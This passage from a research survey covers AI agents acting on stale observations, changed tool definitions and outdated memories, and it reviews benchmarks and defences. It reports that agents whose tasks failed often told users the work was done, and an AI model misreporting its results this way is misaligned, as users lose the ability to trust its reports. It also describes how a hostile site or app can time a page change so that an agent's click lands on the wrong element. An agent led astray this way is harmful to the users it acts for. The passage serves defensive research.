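### Is an agent at fault if nobody told it about the change?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the agent had no reason to suspect that the file had changed. It had read the value 100, and a person who had read the file a minute earlier would probably have given the same answer. The error would still be an evidence-grounding defect under Sheng and colleagues' definition, because the agent could have read the file again. But an agent that rechecked everything before every action would finish very little.

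In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) agree that a failure after an unannounced change does not show that an agent ignored a known update. Their experiments help to show how far the lack of notice explains such failures, because they made the same change each time but varied how much the agent was told. One task was to book a clinic appointment that fitted the information in a user's mail and calendar. After the booking site displayed a session's location, the location changed. The original page stayed available and showed the new location.

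Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly when it received no further information. It completed 2 when the confirmation page included a reminder to check the session and a link to it, and 15 when the page also displayed the current location. The objection applies to the first result but not the second, because in the second case the agent had been told what to check and where. Some failures may have had causes other than trusting the old location, since a booking also had to meet several other conditions and displaying the location saved the agent some steps.

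The same model did much better on a second task, in which it had to approve insurance claims. The correct amount was

$$\min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\; \text{current limit}),$$

and the limit changed after the agent had seen it. Opus 5 got all 10 claims right without any notice, because it looked up the policy again unprompted. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without notice and 9 when the form displayed the current policy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0 and 5. The instructions for this task referred explicitly to the policy in force at the time of approval, which the clinic instructions did not. This may be why Opus checked, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

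The samples are small, with one run per case. The gain from displaying the clinic location remains statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran, but Sonnet's gain does not. Their harness started a new model call at each step and supplied only a short memo and a list of recent actions, so agents that keep their full history might behave differently.

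Harness builders should not rely on the agent to check for silent changes. Showing Opus the current value when it had to decide worked far better than reminding it to look. Where this isn't possible, an instruction that states when a value must be correct may help and is easy to try.

### Can agents use elapsed time as a warning?

If an agent gets no notice of a change, its best clue that an observation is out of date may be how long ago it looked. Elapsed time is useful when a user returns to a session after the weekend, but not when the change comes soon after the observation. In Liu and colleagues' test, the file changed immediately after the agent read it, and pages can change even while the model is choosing its next action.

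The models that Cheng and colleagues tested used this clue poorly, a weakness the researchers call temporal blindness. Their 76 scenarios range from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change within seconds. The delay before the last question was about three minutes, three days or three months in the slow-changing scenarios, and about three seconds, three minutes or three hours in the fast-changing ones. The researchers kept only the cases in which people clearly agreed on whether the agent should call its tool again, so the low scores reported earlier did not come from borderline cases.

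The models called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delay was about the same. They seem to have judged elapsed time by the number of messages. The Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Calculating the elapsed time for the models and stating it in a note, such as "2 minutes passed", raised the scores of a few by one to four percentage points but did not help most of them.

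Giving models a general reminder that the environment may change and that they should be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to call a tool again helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models to prefer the choices people had made, and all five improved greatly on scenarios outside the training data. But the standard was always human preference, and none of the data in these conversations actually changed, so the test measures whether a model shares people's expectations about change, not whether it avoids wrong answers.

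Newer models can tell how much time has passed if their context contains evidence of it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three models how long they had just spent on a task. In a normal session, which contains clues such as log timestamps and the duration of tool calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without these clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 2.6. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the estimates were almost exact. The study did not test whether the models then recheck old information, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have the problem Cheng and colleagues found.

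An agent that knows the time still has to choose what to recheck, since each check uses up a step. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, give each of the agent's beliefs a priority,

$$\rho = c + d + s + u,$$

where $c$ is the belief's importance to the task, $d$ its connection to the next action, $s$ the time since the agent last checked it, and $u$ the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent checks the belief with the highest score if that score passes a threshold. In the deployment example, the database name would score high on the first two terms just before the agent runs the command, and a README file would score low. With GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, this method left the agent with more accurate beliefs at the end of simulated tasks than no checking did. But accurate beliefs don't guarantee a finished task, because the checks leave fewer steps for the work.

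Song and Cai also separate changes the agent causes from those that happen independently. An agent can often infer the first kind from its own history, as when it has just edited a file, but it can infer little from that history about what a colleague has done. In their score, $s$ grows at the same rate for every belief and reaches its maximum after ten steps, so a stock price and a baggage policy would seem equally outdated after the same delay. A web server avoids this by giving each reply its own lifetime, and an agent's tools could do the same.

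## What happens when a web page changes while the agent is deciding?

An agent that looks at a web page again just before each action is less likely to act on a stale observation, but it still can, because the model needs several seconds to turn an observation into a click and the page can change in that time. The check-to-use gap is the time between an observation and the action based on it. The observations in the previous section mostly went out of date over several steps, but here the page changes within a single step.

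### An old problem in operating systems

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces it to two research projects of the 1970s and describes the standard case on Unix. A program with administrator rights has to save data in an ordinary user's file, `/tmp/X`. It first checks that the user may write to the file, then opens it and writes. If someone replaces the file with a link to the system's password file between the check and the opening, the program writes to the password file, for which it never checked the user's permission.

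Such a flaw can occur only if the program leaves an interval between checking a file and using it, and someone else can change the file during that interval. In file systems, the interval usually lasts milliseconds, as Wei and Pu showed in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005), so the change has to come at almost exactly the right moment.

Agents can take several seconds to act on what they observe. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting action, with a range from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds for agents that operate Android phones, depending on the agent and the task. Most of this time goes to running the model and sending data to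 and from it, so making the model think longer for safety increases the delay.

If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the formula from the previous section gives a chance of about 10% that it changes during a gap of 6.51 seconds. For a gap of 5 milliseconds, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Most changes to a page don't affect the agent's next action, but an agent that takes 20 actions runs this risk 20 times.

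### Which changes matter?

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a condition that separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and $s_u$ its state when the action takes effect. Let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The agent is in trouble if

$$s_c \neq s_u \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

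A ticking clock on the page meets only the first half of this condition. The second half requires that the same action now refers to something else, which can happen in three ways.

The layout can change before the agent clicks. When the Forbes homepage first loads, it shows articles, and an agent may decide to click a spot that lets it continue reading. Shortly afterwards an advertisement loads over part of that spot, so the agent's click lands on the advertisement and opens the advertiser's page. A person would normally see the advertisement appear and move the mouse.

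A value can change while the layout stays the same. In one of the test pages that Jiang and colleagues built, a user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price is $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks. The agent clicks the right button, but the purchase now exceeds the user's limit. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the change there either.

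Finally, something the agent needs can expire. For example, a website may give the agent a one-time login code that stops working before the agent submits it. The agent then asks for another code and may again take too long, so it can keep failing indefinitely. The formula fits this case only loosely, because the agent types the intended code into the right field but the server no longer accepts it.

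### An accident and an attack use the same gap

The overlay on the Forbes page wasn't an attack, but a dishonest site could show a similar one on purpose and place its own button where the agent was about to click. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the website, has no access to the agent, its model or its instructions, and serves a page that works normally for human visitors. Phones have the same problem. Qian and colleagues show an agent that is about to send a message when a call comes in, and its tap answers the call instead. A malicious app can deliberately switch the screen in the few seconds before the agent taps.

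In both cases the model reads a genuine screen and makes a sensible decision. A filter that searches the page for malicious instructions would find none, and a more careful reader would have made the same choice. But a defence only has to detect that the page no longer matches the one the model saw, which doesn't require working out anyone's intentions.

Intent matters when estimating the risk. An accidental change falls within the gap between observation and action only by chance, whereas a hostile site can time a change to fall there, which is easy when the gap lasts several seconds. The rate of accidents on ordinary websites is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would fare on a hostile one.

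### Ten agents on fourteen pages

Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents on a benchmark called DynWeb. Nine of its 14 test cases use pages built to change on a fixed schedule. Three of these change their layout, four change a value such as a price or the remaining stock, and two contain something that expires. The other five cases use real websites. On eBay and Amazon, the agent had to open one promotion from a rotating display. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, it had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin. In Google Sheets, it had to fill in a cell while other people were editing.

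Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) succeeded in all five layout cases but failed in the remaining nine.

These three agents specify an element in the page's underlying structure, such as a particular link, while most of the others click at screen coordinates. The browser delivers a click at coordinates to whatever is there at that moment. An action that specifies a link still reaches it if an advertisement pushes it down the page. If the link disappears, the action usually fails with an error, which is much better than clicking on something else.

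How an agent reads the page seems to matter less than how it acts. Midscene also receives the page's structure, but it acts through coordinates and failed in every case.

Unix programs can use a similar remedy. The system looks up a path such as `/tmp/X` afresh each time a program uses it, so the same path can later lead to a different file. Once a program has opened a file, it can use a file descriptor, a number that refers directly to that file. Bishop and Dilger point out that another program cannot make the descriptor refer to a different file. But the file's contents can still change, just as the price can still change from $500 when the agent identifies the "Buy" button by name. Naming the element doesn't stop a one-time code from expiring either.

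The results show that many kinds of agents can fail this way, but not that such failures are common. The constructed pages' changes are timed to expose the gap, and some of the real cases are very strict. In one, an answer about Apple's share price counted as wrong if the page showed a newer price by the time the agent gave it. That price can change every few seconds during trading hours, so a person typing it into a message would often fail too.

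Many other benchmarks have the opposite bias because the page effectively waits for the agent. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of waiting with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model that had to click on a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. The model succeeded in all 100 trials when the clock stopped while it was deciding, but failed in all 100 when the clock kept running, because it took about 5.3 seconds. In another task, it had to click on a balloon drifting across the screen at 8 pixels per second. It acted before the deadline every time but always missed, because it aimed at where the balloon had been.

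### Checking the page just before the click

The model can't look at the page while it is producing its answer, but the harness can. Jiang and colleagues built a defence called pre-execution validation on this basis:

1. When the agent observes the page, the harness switches on two monitors that are standard features of web browsers. One reports elements that appear or disappear, changed text, and changes to properties such as whether a button works. The other reports when visible elements change size.
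2. The monitors record these changes while the model decides what to do. They ignore some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
3. Immediately before acting, the harness reads the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

They tested the defence on one agent, OpenAI's sample application for computer use, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if the agent went wrong in any run. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds.

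They also added a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions, but the agent still failed in every case. Such a warning doesn't give the model a newer view of the page or shorten the gap between observing and acting.

A perfect score here means that the agent never carried out the wrong action, but it may not have completed the task. An agent that stops before paying $700 has done what the user wanted, while one that stops before submitting an expired code still hasn't logged in.

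The defence also leaves a short gap of its own, about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. To hit it, a hostile site would have to guess when the model will finish. If the model's planning time varies evenly over a range of 5 seconds, the best possible guess succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.13}{5} = 2.6\%.$$

In practice, Jiang and colleagues succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with a fixed guess and 3 of 1,000 with random guesses. Planning times probably varied more than assumed in the simple calculation.

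The defence's main drawback appears on pages that change constantly. It checks whether the page has changed, but not whether the change affects the action, so a new advertisement at the bottom of the page can cancel a click at the top. Suppose a page changes at random every 5 seconds on average and the model needs 10 seconds to decide. The chance that nothing changes in that time is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, so the harness would cancel roughly six out of seven actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary stops, but the 0.05-second figure doesn't include the time lost to them.

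Xu tested a check that compares screenshots instead. Just before the click, the harness takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one, first in a small square around the target and then across the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds, while asking the model to look again would add about 5 seconds and roughly double the time per step.

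With Claude Opus 4.6, the check stopped the action in all 180 trials in which something visibly changed, and it raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs. But it cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the small square have changed. That is about 64 by 64 pixels on the screen Xu used, so a video or rotating advertisement would easily trigger a cancellation.

The screenshot check also missed changes to a page's behavior that didn't alter its appearance. It stopped only 1 of 45 actions involving such changes, and did so by accident. Monitoring the page's structure can reveal some of these changes, but not a window from another program that covers the browser. An agent that works across a whole desktop would need both checks.

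### What to do after a change

After an action is cancelled, the agent can show the model the new page and let it decide again, but this takes another few seconds, in which the page can change again. Chen and Wang compared this with carrying out the original action anyway, and with updating only the outdated detail of the action without calling the model again. For the balloon, that detail was its position, which a small program read from the latest screenshot. The table gives successes out of 100 for Qwen3.8-27B.

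| What changed while the model was deciding | Original action | Model decides again | Detail updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumped once and then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A new login code replaced the old one | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushed a button down the page | 0 | not reported | 100 |

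Deciding again worked when the page changed once and then settled. When the balloon kept moving, the second decision was also out of date. At the lower speed, deciding again made the agent certain to fail when it would otherwise have been certain to succeed. A second call to the model took up to 6.1 seconds, while updating the detail took about a thousandth of a second.

Updating works only if the user's intention determines the new value. Someone who wants to click "Continue" doesn't care where the button is, and someone logging in wants whichever code is valid. The ticket price is different, because it was the reason for the decision. A program that replaced $500 with $700 and went ahead would make the mistake the user wanted to avoid. Chen and Wang found the same limit in a simulated trading task, where a buy signal turned into a sell signal and the model had to decide again. Their updates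 are also specific to each task, so someone has to write the program that finds the balloon or the code.

### Can the check and the action be a single step?

Operating systems avoid many of these flaws by combining the check and the use into one operation that nothing can interrupt. In *Mind the Gap* (not the Android study with the same main title), Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tried this with agents that call tools instead of clicking. They studied the gap between two tool calls, such as between seeing that a meeting slot is free and booking it.

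The TOCTOU-Bench benchmark has 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. Of these, 56 are labelled vulnerable because a later call relies on something that an earlier call read and that could have changed in between. The label means only that this error could occur in the task, whether or not it did.

They tested three defences with GPT-4o, an old model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that checked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It had access to the tools' descriptions but not to the user's request.

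The third defence combined two calls into one tool, so the second ran without waiting for the model. With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 of 66 plans being vulnerable, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

Fusing two calls means the model no longer sees the first result before the second call runs. This works if a program can check the condition, as in "book the slot if it is free", but not if the model has to judge it, as in "reply if the customer sounds upset".

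Browsers currently offer no general way to do the same for a click. Jiang and colleagues propose that the browser briefly freeze the part of the page around the target while the agent acts. They also propose that the agent send its action with a condition, such as the identity and position of the button, and that the browser act only if the condition still holds. If the condition included the displayed price, the browser would not click "Buy" at $700, however long the model had taken. If the shop had raised the price without updating the page, only the shop's server could prevent the purchase, for instance by rejecting the order if the price exceeded a maximum the buyer had submitted.

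## Why do agents go on using a tool the old way after it has changed?

When a tool changes between tasks, an agent's knowledge of how to use it goes out of date. An agent that has successfully scheduled a meeting has a working example of the tool call in its history or notes. It tends to repeat that example, even when it no longer matches the tool's current definition.

### Tools that change without an error

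Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, sends a definition of each tool to the harness, which passes it to the model. The definition contains the tool's name, a description and usually the fields it accepts. The server's developers can change these definitions at any time, even during a session.

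Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. *SchemaCaps* (2026) lists VS Code and Claude Code among the programs that start using a changed definition without asking the user to approve the tool again.

A tool can change while the version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22, seven tools gave results that had drifted from the original ones, although every server's recorded version was unchanged.

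A change can also reverse the effect of a call that remains valid. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent create a code repository by giving only a name. Kim and Kang (2026) confirmed in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that version 1.4.0 makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. If an agent has learned from version 1.4.0 that a name is enough to create a private repository, and the server is then rolled back to 1.3.0, the same call publishes the code. Kim and Kang reproduced this reversal by rolling back the servers while a call was waiting to run, though they recorded the requests locally and created no real repositories.

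### An experienced agent and a newcomer do the same task

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's own experience contributes to such failures. It uses a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each built in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar's field for participants is called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. If an agent uses the wrong name, the service reports that it has accepted the call but ignores the field and stores an event without participants. This failure is realistic, since four of five production endpoints in a test the paper cites also ignored an unrecognised field.

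Three of the changes affect a field or its permitted values. In four others, a number keeps its range but changes its meaning. For example, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other, and a duration of 60 means minutes or seconds depending on the version.

The researchers gave agents the same final task under three conditions:

- **No experience:** the agent has not used the service before.
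- **Valid experience:** the agent has completed a similar task on the same version.
- **Out-of-date experience:** the agent has completed a similar task on the other version.

The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and only successful attempts counted. Each change was tested in both directions, so the results don't depend on one version being harder. The agents could always search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored. A program then compared the stored result with the user's request.

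The six models were Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The study included 12,624 episodes across all its conditions. The researchers excluded 136 of them, mostly because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task. The table shows the share of final tasks that succeeded.

| Where the agent could find the current usage | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
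|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation only: a field or value changed | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Documentation only: a number changed its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Tool definition and documentation: a field or value changed | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The last row is the most surprising. The definition shown to the agents listed `guests`, and agents new to the tool almost always used it, but most agents that had used the other version still tried `attendees` first.

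The first row describes incomplete documentation, which is common in practice. Agents new to the tool had to guess what a number meant. They succeeded every time when January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs when it was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess. Agents with out-of-date experience confidently used the old meaning in all their first calls, where a newcomer's guess would often have been right. The 23% that succeeded corrected themselves afterwards.

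These figures give a rough idea of when experience is worth having. If a tool has changed with probability $q$ since the agent last used it, an agent that relies on experience succeeds with probability

$$(1-q)\cdot 1.00 + q\cdot 0.23 = 1 - 0.77q.$$

This exceeds the newcomer's 63% as long as $q$ is below about 48%. Few tools change that often between tasks, so an agent with incomplete documentation should usually keep its experience. With complete documentation, newcomers succeed nearly every time, so experience mainly saves effort, and any chance that the tool has changed makes that experience less worth keeping.

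### The agents stop checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents new to the tool searched it in every run before making a change. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid, which they couldn't have known without looking. They also ignored information they didn't have to search for. For example, GLM noticed that the current definition no longer contained `duration_minutes` but decided, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

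A successful call can be enough to make an agent keep using a tool the old way, even without old documentation in the conversation. When the change concerned a field's name or the structure of the call, agents had completed 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without opening the documentation, yet in 61% of the runs that followed, the first call still used the old field. The habit grew stronger with repetition. After one earlier task, 46% of runs with out-of-date experience succeeded, but after ten only 26% did.

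The user would seldom have learned of the failure from the agent's reply. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. One reply named two people as attendees of an event that had no participants. With incomplete documentation, the agents reported success in 92% of failures.

Agents that began with the old usage usually succeeded if they did a read-back and failed if they didn't. A read-back means reading the stored result after a write to check that it is what the agent intended. In cases where the tool definition showed the change or only a number's meaning had changed, 94 of the 97 runs that began with the old usage and then included a read-back succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that began the same way but included no read-back failed.

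Whether a model checks its results also explains most of the difference between models. Qwen3.8-Flash used the old form in 88% of its first calls, about as often as the others, but it checked every result and completed every task. MiniMax-M3 never checked and completed 5% of tasks. With incomplete documentation, the six models succeeded in 23% of runs on average, but Qwen succeeded in 93%, GLM in 40%, and the other four in 2% or fewer.

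Reusing a method that worked is riskier for the agent than for a person. Someone who has used a calendar for a year doesn't reread its manual before each meeting, but the calendar would show them an event with no guests, whereas the agent received only "accepted". Ignoring the current definition is hard to excuse when it was already in the agent's context. Even when the documentation was incomplete, the agent could have checked the stored result, so these failures count as evidence-grounding defects.

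### A warning helps little, but checking the result works

Xu and colleagues then tried to prevent the failure by adding to the agent's context or changing what the service returned. All the agents in the next table had out-of-date experience in their conversation. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test, and the number of model calls is for complete documentation.

| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
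|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction beside the user's request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | – | 3.5 |
| The documentation itself, beside the user's request | 99% | – | 2.9 |
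| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| The stored result in every reply from the service | 79% | – | 4.6 |

The update notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation for details, but the agent ran a search before its first write in only 7% of runs. An agent can know that a service has changed without knowing that the change affects its next call.

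Putting the instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) did harm. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. They had read the documentation once, before the tool changed, and seem to have assumed that was enough. In one run, GLM reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format "from the previous search", which fits this explanation. When the same sentence was placed next to the new request, every agent searched. This placement added few model calls, raising the number from 2.9 to 3.6 when the agent's experience was still valid.

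But reading the documentation doesn't help if it lacks the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent followed the instruction placed next to the request, and success rose only from 23% to 25%.

Reading back the result works with or without complete documentation because it doesn't depend on anyone having described the change. If an agent sets a task's priority to 1 and then reads "Lowest", it can try 4. But this takes more model calls. An agent with valid experience needed about three per task, while one told to read back and correct its work needed 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 without. It also works only for actions the agent can undo. Reading an email after sending it may reveal the mistake, but the recipient already has the message.

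When the service included the stored result in its reply, agents no longer had to remember to check it. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 33% to 98%, but MiniMax's rose only to 43%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the reply showed the wrong result and the agent did not correct it.

### Why earlier studies could miss the effect

Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of having the agent produce it, because this is cheaper and easier to control. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this by writing an earlier task in which the agent made the correct call and then read back the result. With this written history, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves.

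The agents had copied the whole procedure, including the check. They read back their first write in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier tasks. When the researchers removed the check from the written history, success fell to 58%. A study that used the careful history would have measured about a fifth of the harm that the agents' own experience caused. Saving notes with a checking step in each example might therefore help agents, though Xu and colleagues did not test this remedy.

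In *MCPEvol-Bench*, memory seems to help agents rather than mislead them. After the tools on 123 MCP servers were changed, GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, and adding a memory module helped agents cope. But each run started with an empty history, so the drop measures how hard the changed tools were to use, not the effect of remembering the old ones.

The experiment on experience also has limits. The services were small and artificial. Each pair of versions differed in one detail, while a real update may change several things and cause at least one visible error. None of the six models was a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all ran in a very simple harness. A product that makes its agent check each result would presumably do much better.

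Xu and colleagues also did not establish why the agents stop checking. Imitation of earlier text is a plausible cause, since the agents also copied details that didn't matter, such as the format of a start time, and copied more after seeing more examples. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that models asked for a plain value were more likely to give an old one when it was repeated near the question. But neither result shows what happens inside a model when it fails to use a new field name.

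### Notes and skills carry the old usage into new sessions

Many agents keep what they learn after a conversation ends by writing notes to a memory file or saving reusable scripts, which developers call skills. To study these notes and scripts, Xu and colleagues gave agents a final task that depended on information from an earlier one, such as who belonged to "my review panel". Agents without any memory completed at most 10% of these final tasks.

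Agents succeeded less often with out-of-date experience than with valid experience, whichever form of memory they used. The loss was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 30 with a skill, 27 with a memory file and 20 when the harness retrieved only the most relevant notes. The agents nearly always remembered the right people but put them in the wrong field. Recording the service's version in the memory file reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20. Adding the current documentation to the file reduced it to 10.

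If an agent's note about a field name is outdated, the service may reject the call and so expose the mistake. But most of what agents store, such as a user's address or the reason for an earlier decision, never produces an error. The agent also can't simply discard this information, as it could in Sun and Zhang's grid game, where the whole current grid was always in view.

### Can an agent tell that a new fact invalidates an old memory?

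Suppose a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but if the assistant then plans his commute by bike, it has failed to connect the two facts.

*STALE*, the source of the earlier LightMem case, consists of 400 such scenarios. The two facts are hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly unrelated talk. In half the scenarios, the new fact concerns the same thing as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, it concerns something else, like the broken leg, and the assistant has to work out the consequence.

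Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a request for help with this week's commute. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for new facts about the same thing as the old fact, and the second is for new facts about something else.

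| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (GPT-4o mini) | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem (GPT-4o mini) | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

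When asked directly, Gemini could usually say that an old fact no longer held, but in most cases it went along with a question that assumed the fact. Software agents often receive requests with such assumptions. For example, a request to "add a participant to the attendees field" assumes that the calendar still has that field, and an agent that trusts the wording will try to use the field even after it is gone.

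The scores probably understate what the models understood. One scenario treats a scorpion found in the user's boot, driven indoors by dry heat, as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so an assistant that keeps the old address until it hears more is not obviously wrong. Similarly, an assistant could reasonably answer a question about bicycle maintenance from someone with a broken leg. These doubts apply mostly when the new fact is about something else and only implies that the old one has changed. The models also scored poorly on questions that assumed the old fact was still true when the new fact directly replaced it. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the latest ones.

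A memory system can find an outdated fact and still fail to update it. In LightMem's records, when a new fact arrived, the system found the old one among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions usually stayed in the store, and neither took priority.

When a new fact arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, uses a model to decide whether each related memory should stay active, be replaced, count as stale or remain unresolved. It also searches areas of the user's life that the change might affect. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so storing the right fact didn't ensure that the model used it.

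### Old and new versions side by side

If a memory store keeps both the old and new versions of a fact, an agent may retrieve the old one, because memory systems usually retrieve by similarity. "X plays for team A" and "X plays for team B" match the question "Which team does X play for?" about equally well. In *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a standard search over 468 such facts ranked an outdated version first in 53% of cases.

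Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases. But the old version nearly always stayed among the five results the model would read, and one of the two models tested gave worse answers with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. Overwriting the old fact avoids this problem if the system recognises that two statements describe the same thing. This is easy when both statements use a full name, but much harder when later statements use only a surname.

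*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an outdated fact left in the context affects a model's answers. Models received four numbered statements and were told that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, their scores fell to 44.6% and 87.8%. The outdated facts often matched what the models had learned in training, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer ones were invented, so prior knowledge may explain part of the drop.

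Dates can also mislead agents. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) put an outdated note beside a correct current entry. Giving the outdated note the later date made the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 follow it 56 percentage points more often on average. An agent that tidies its notes can easily create the same problem by copying an old fact into a new file with today's date. The date would be useful if it recorded when someone last checked the fact.

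### Which memories does an agent check?

A memory system can link each note to the record it came from, so that an agent can open the record and check whether the note is still true. An agent with hundreds of notes can't open every record, so it has to choose which ones to open.

Nakayashiki (2026, *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*) gave agents six one-line memories from a company's past and let them open two source records before choosing what to do. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. A newer record withdrew this warning, and a rival's price cut now made the discount attractive. Agents that opened the old record would also see the newer one, so a single check was enough to learn that the warning no longer applied.

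In the first run, six models (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) checked the warning in only 20% of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the memory with a neutral sentence, they checked the same memory in 67%. The models apparently saw less need to check a statement that sounded final.

As a result, the agents followed the withdrawn warning in 77% of the episodes in which a newer record existed. All 32 agents that opened the record on their own made the choice it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to deliver that record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten more models from other organisations, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

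The result depends heavily on how many records the agent may open.

| Records the agent could open, out of six | Checked the warning | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |
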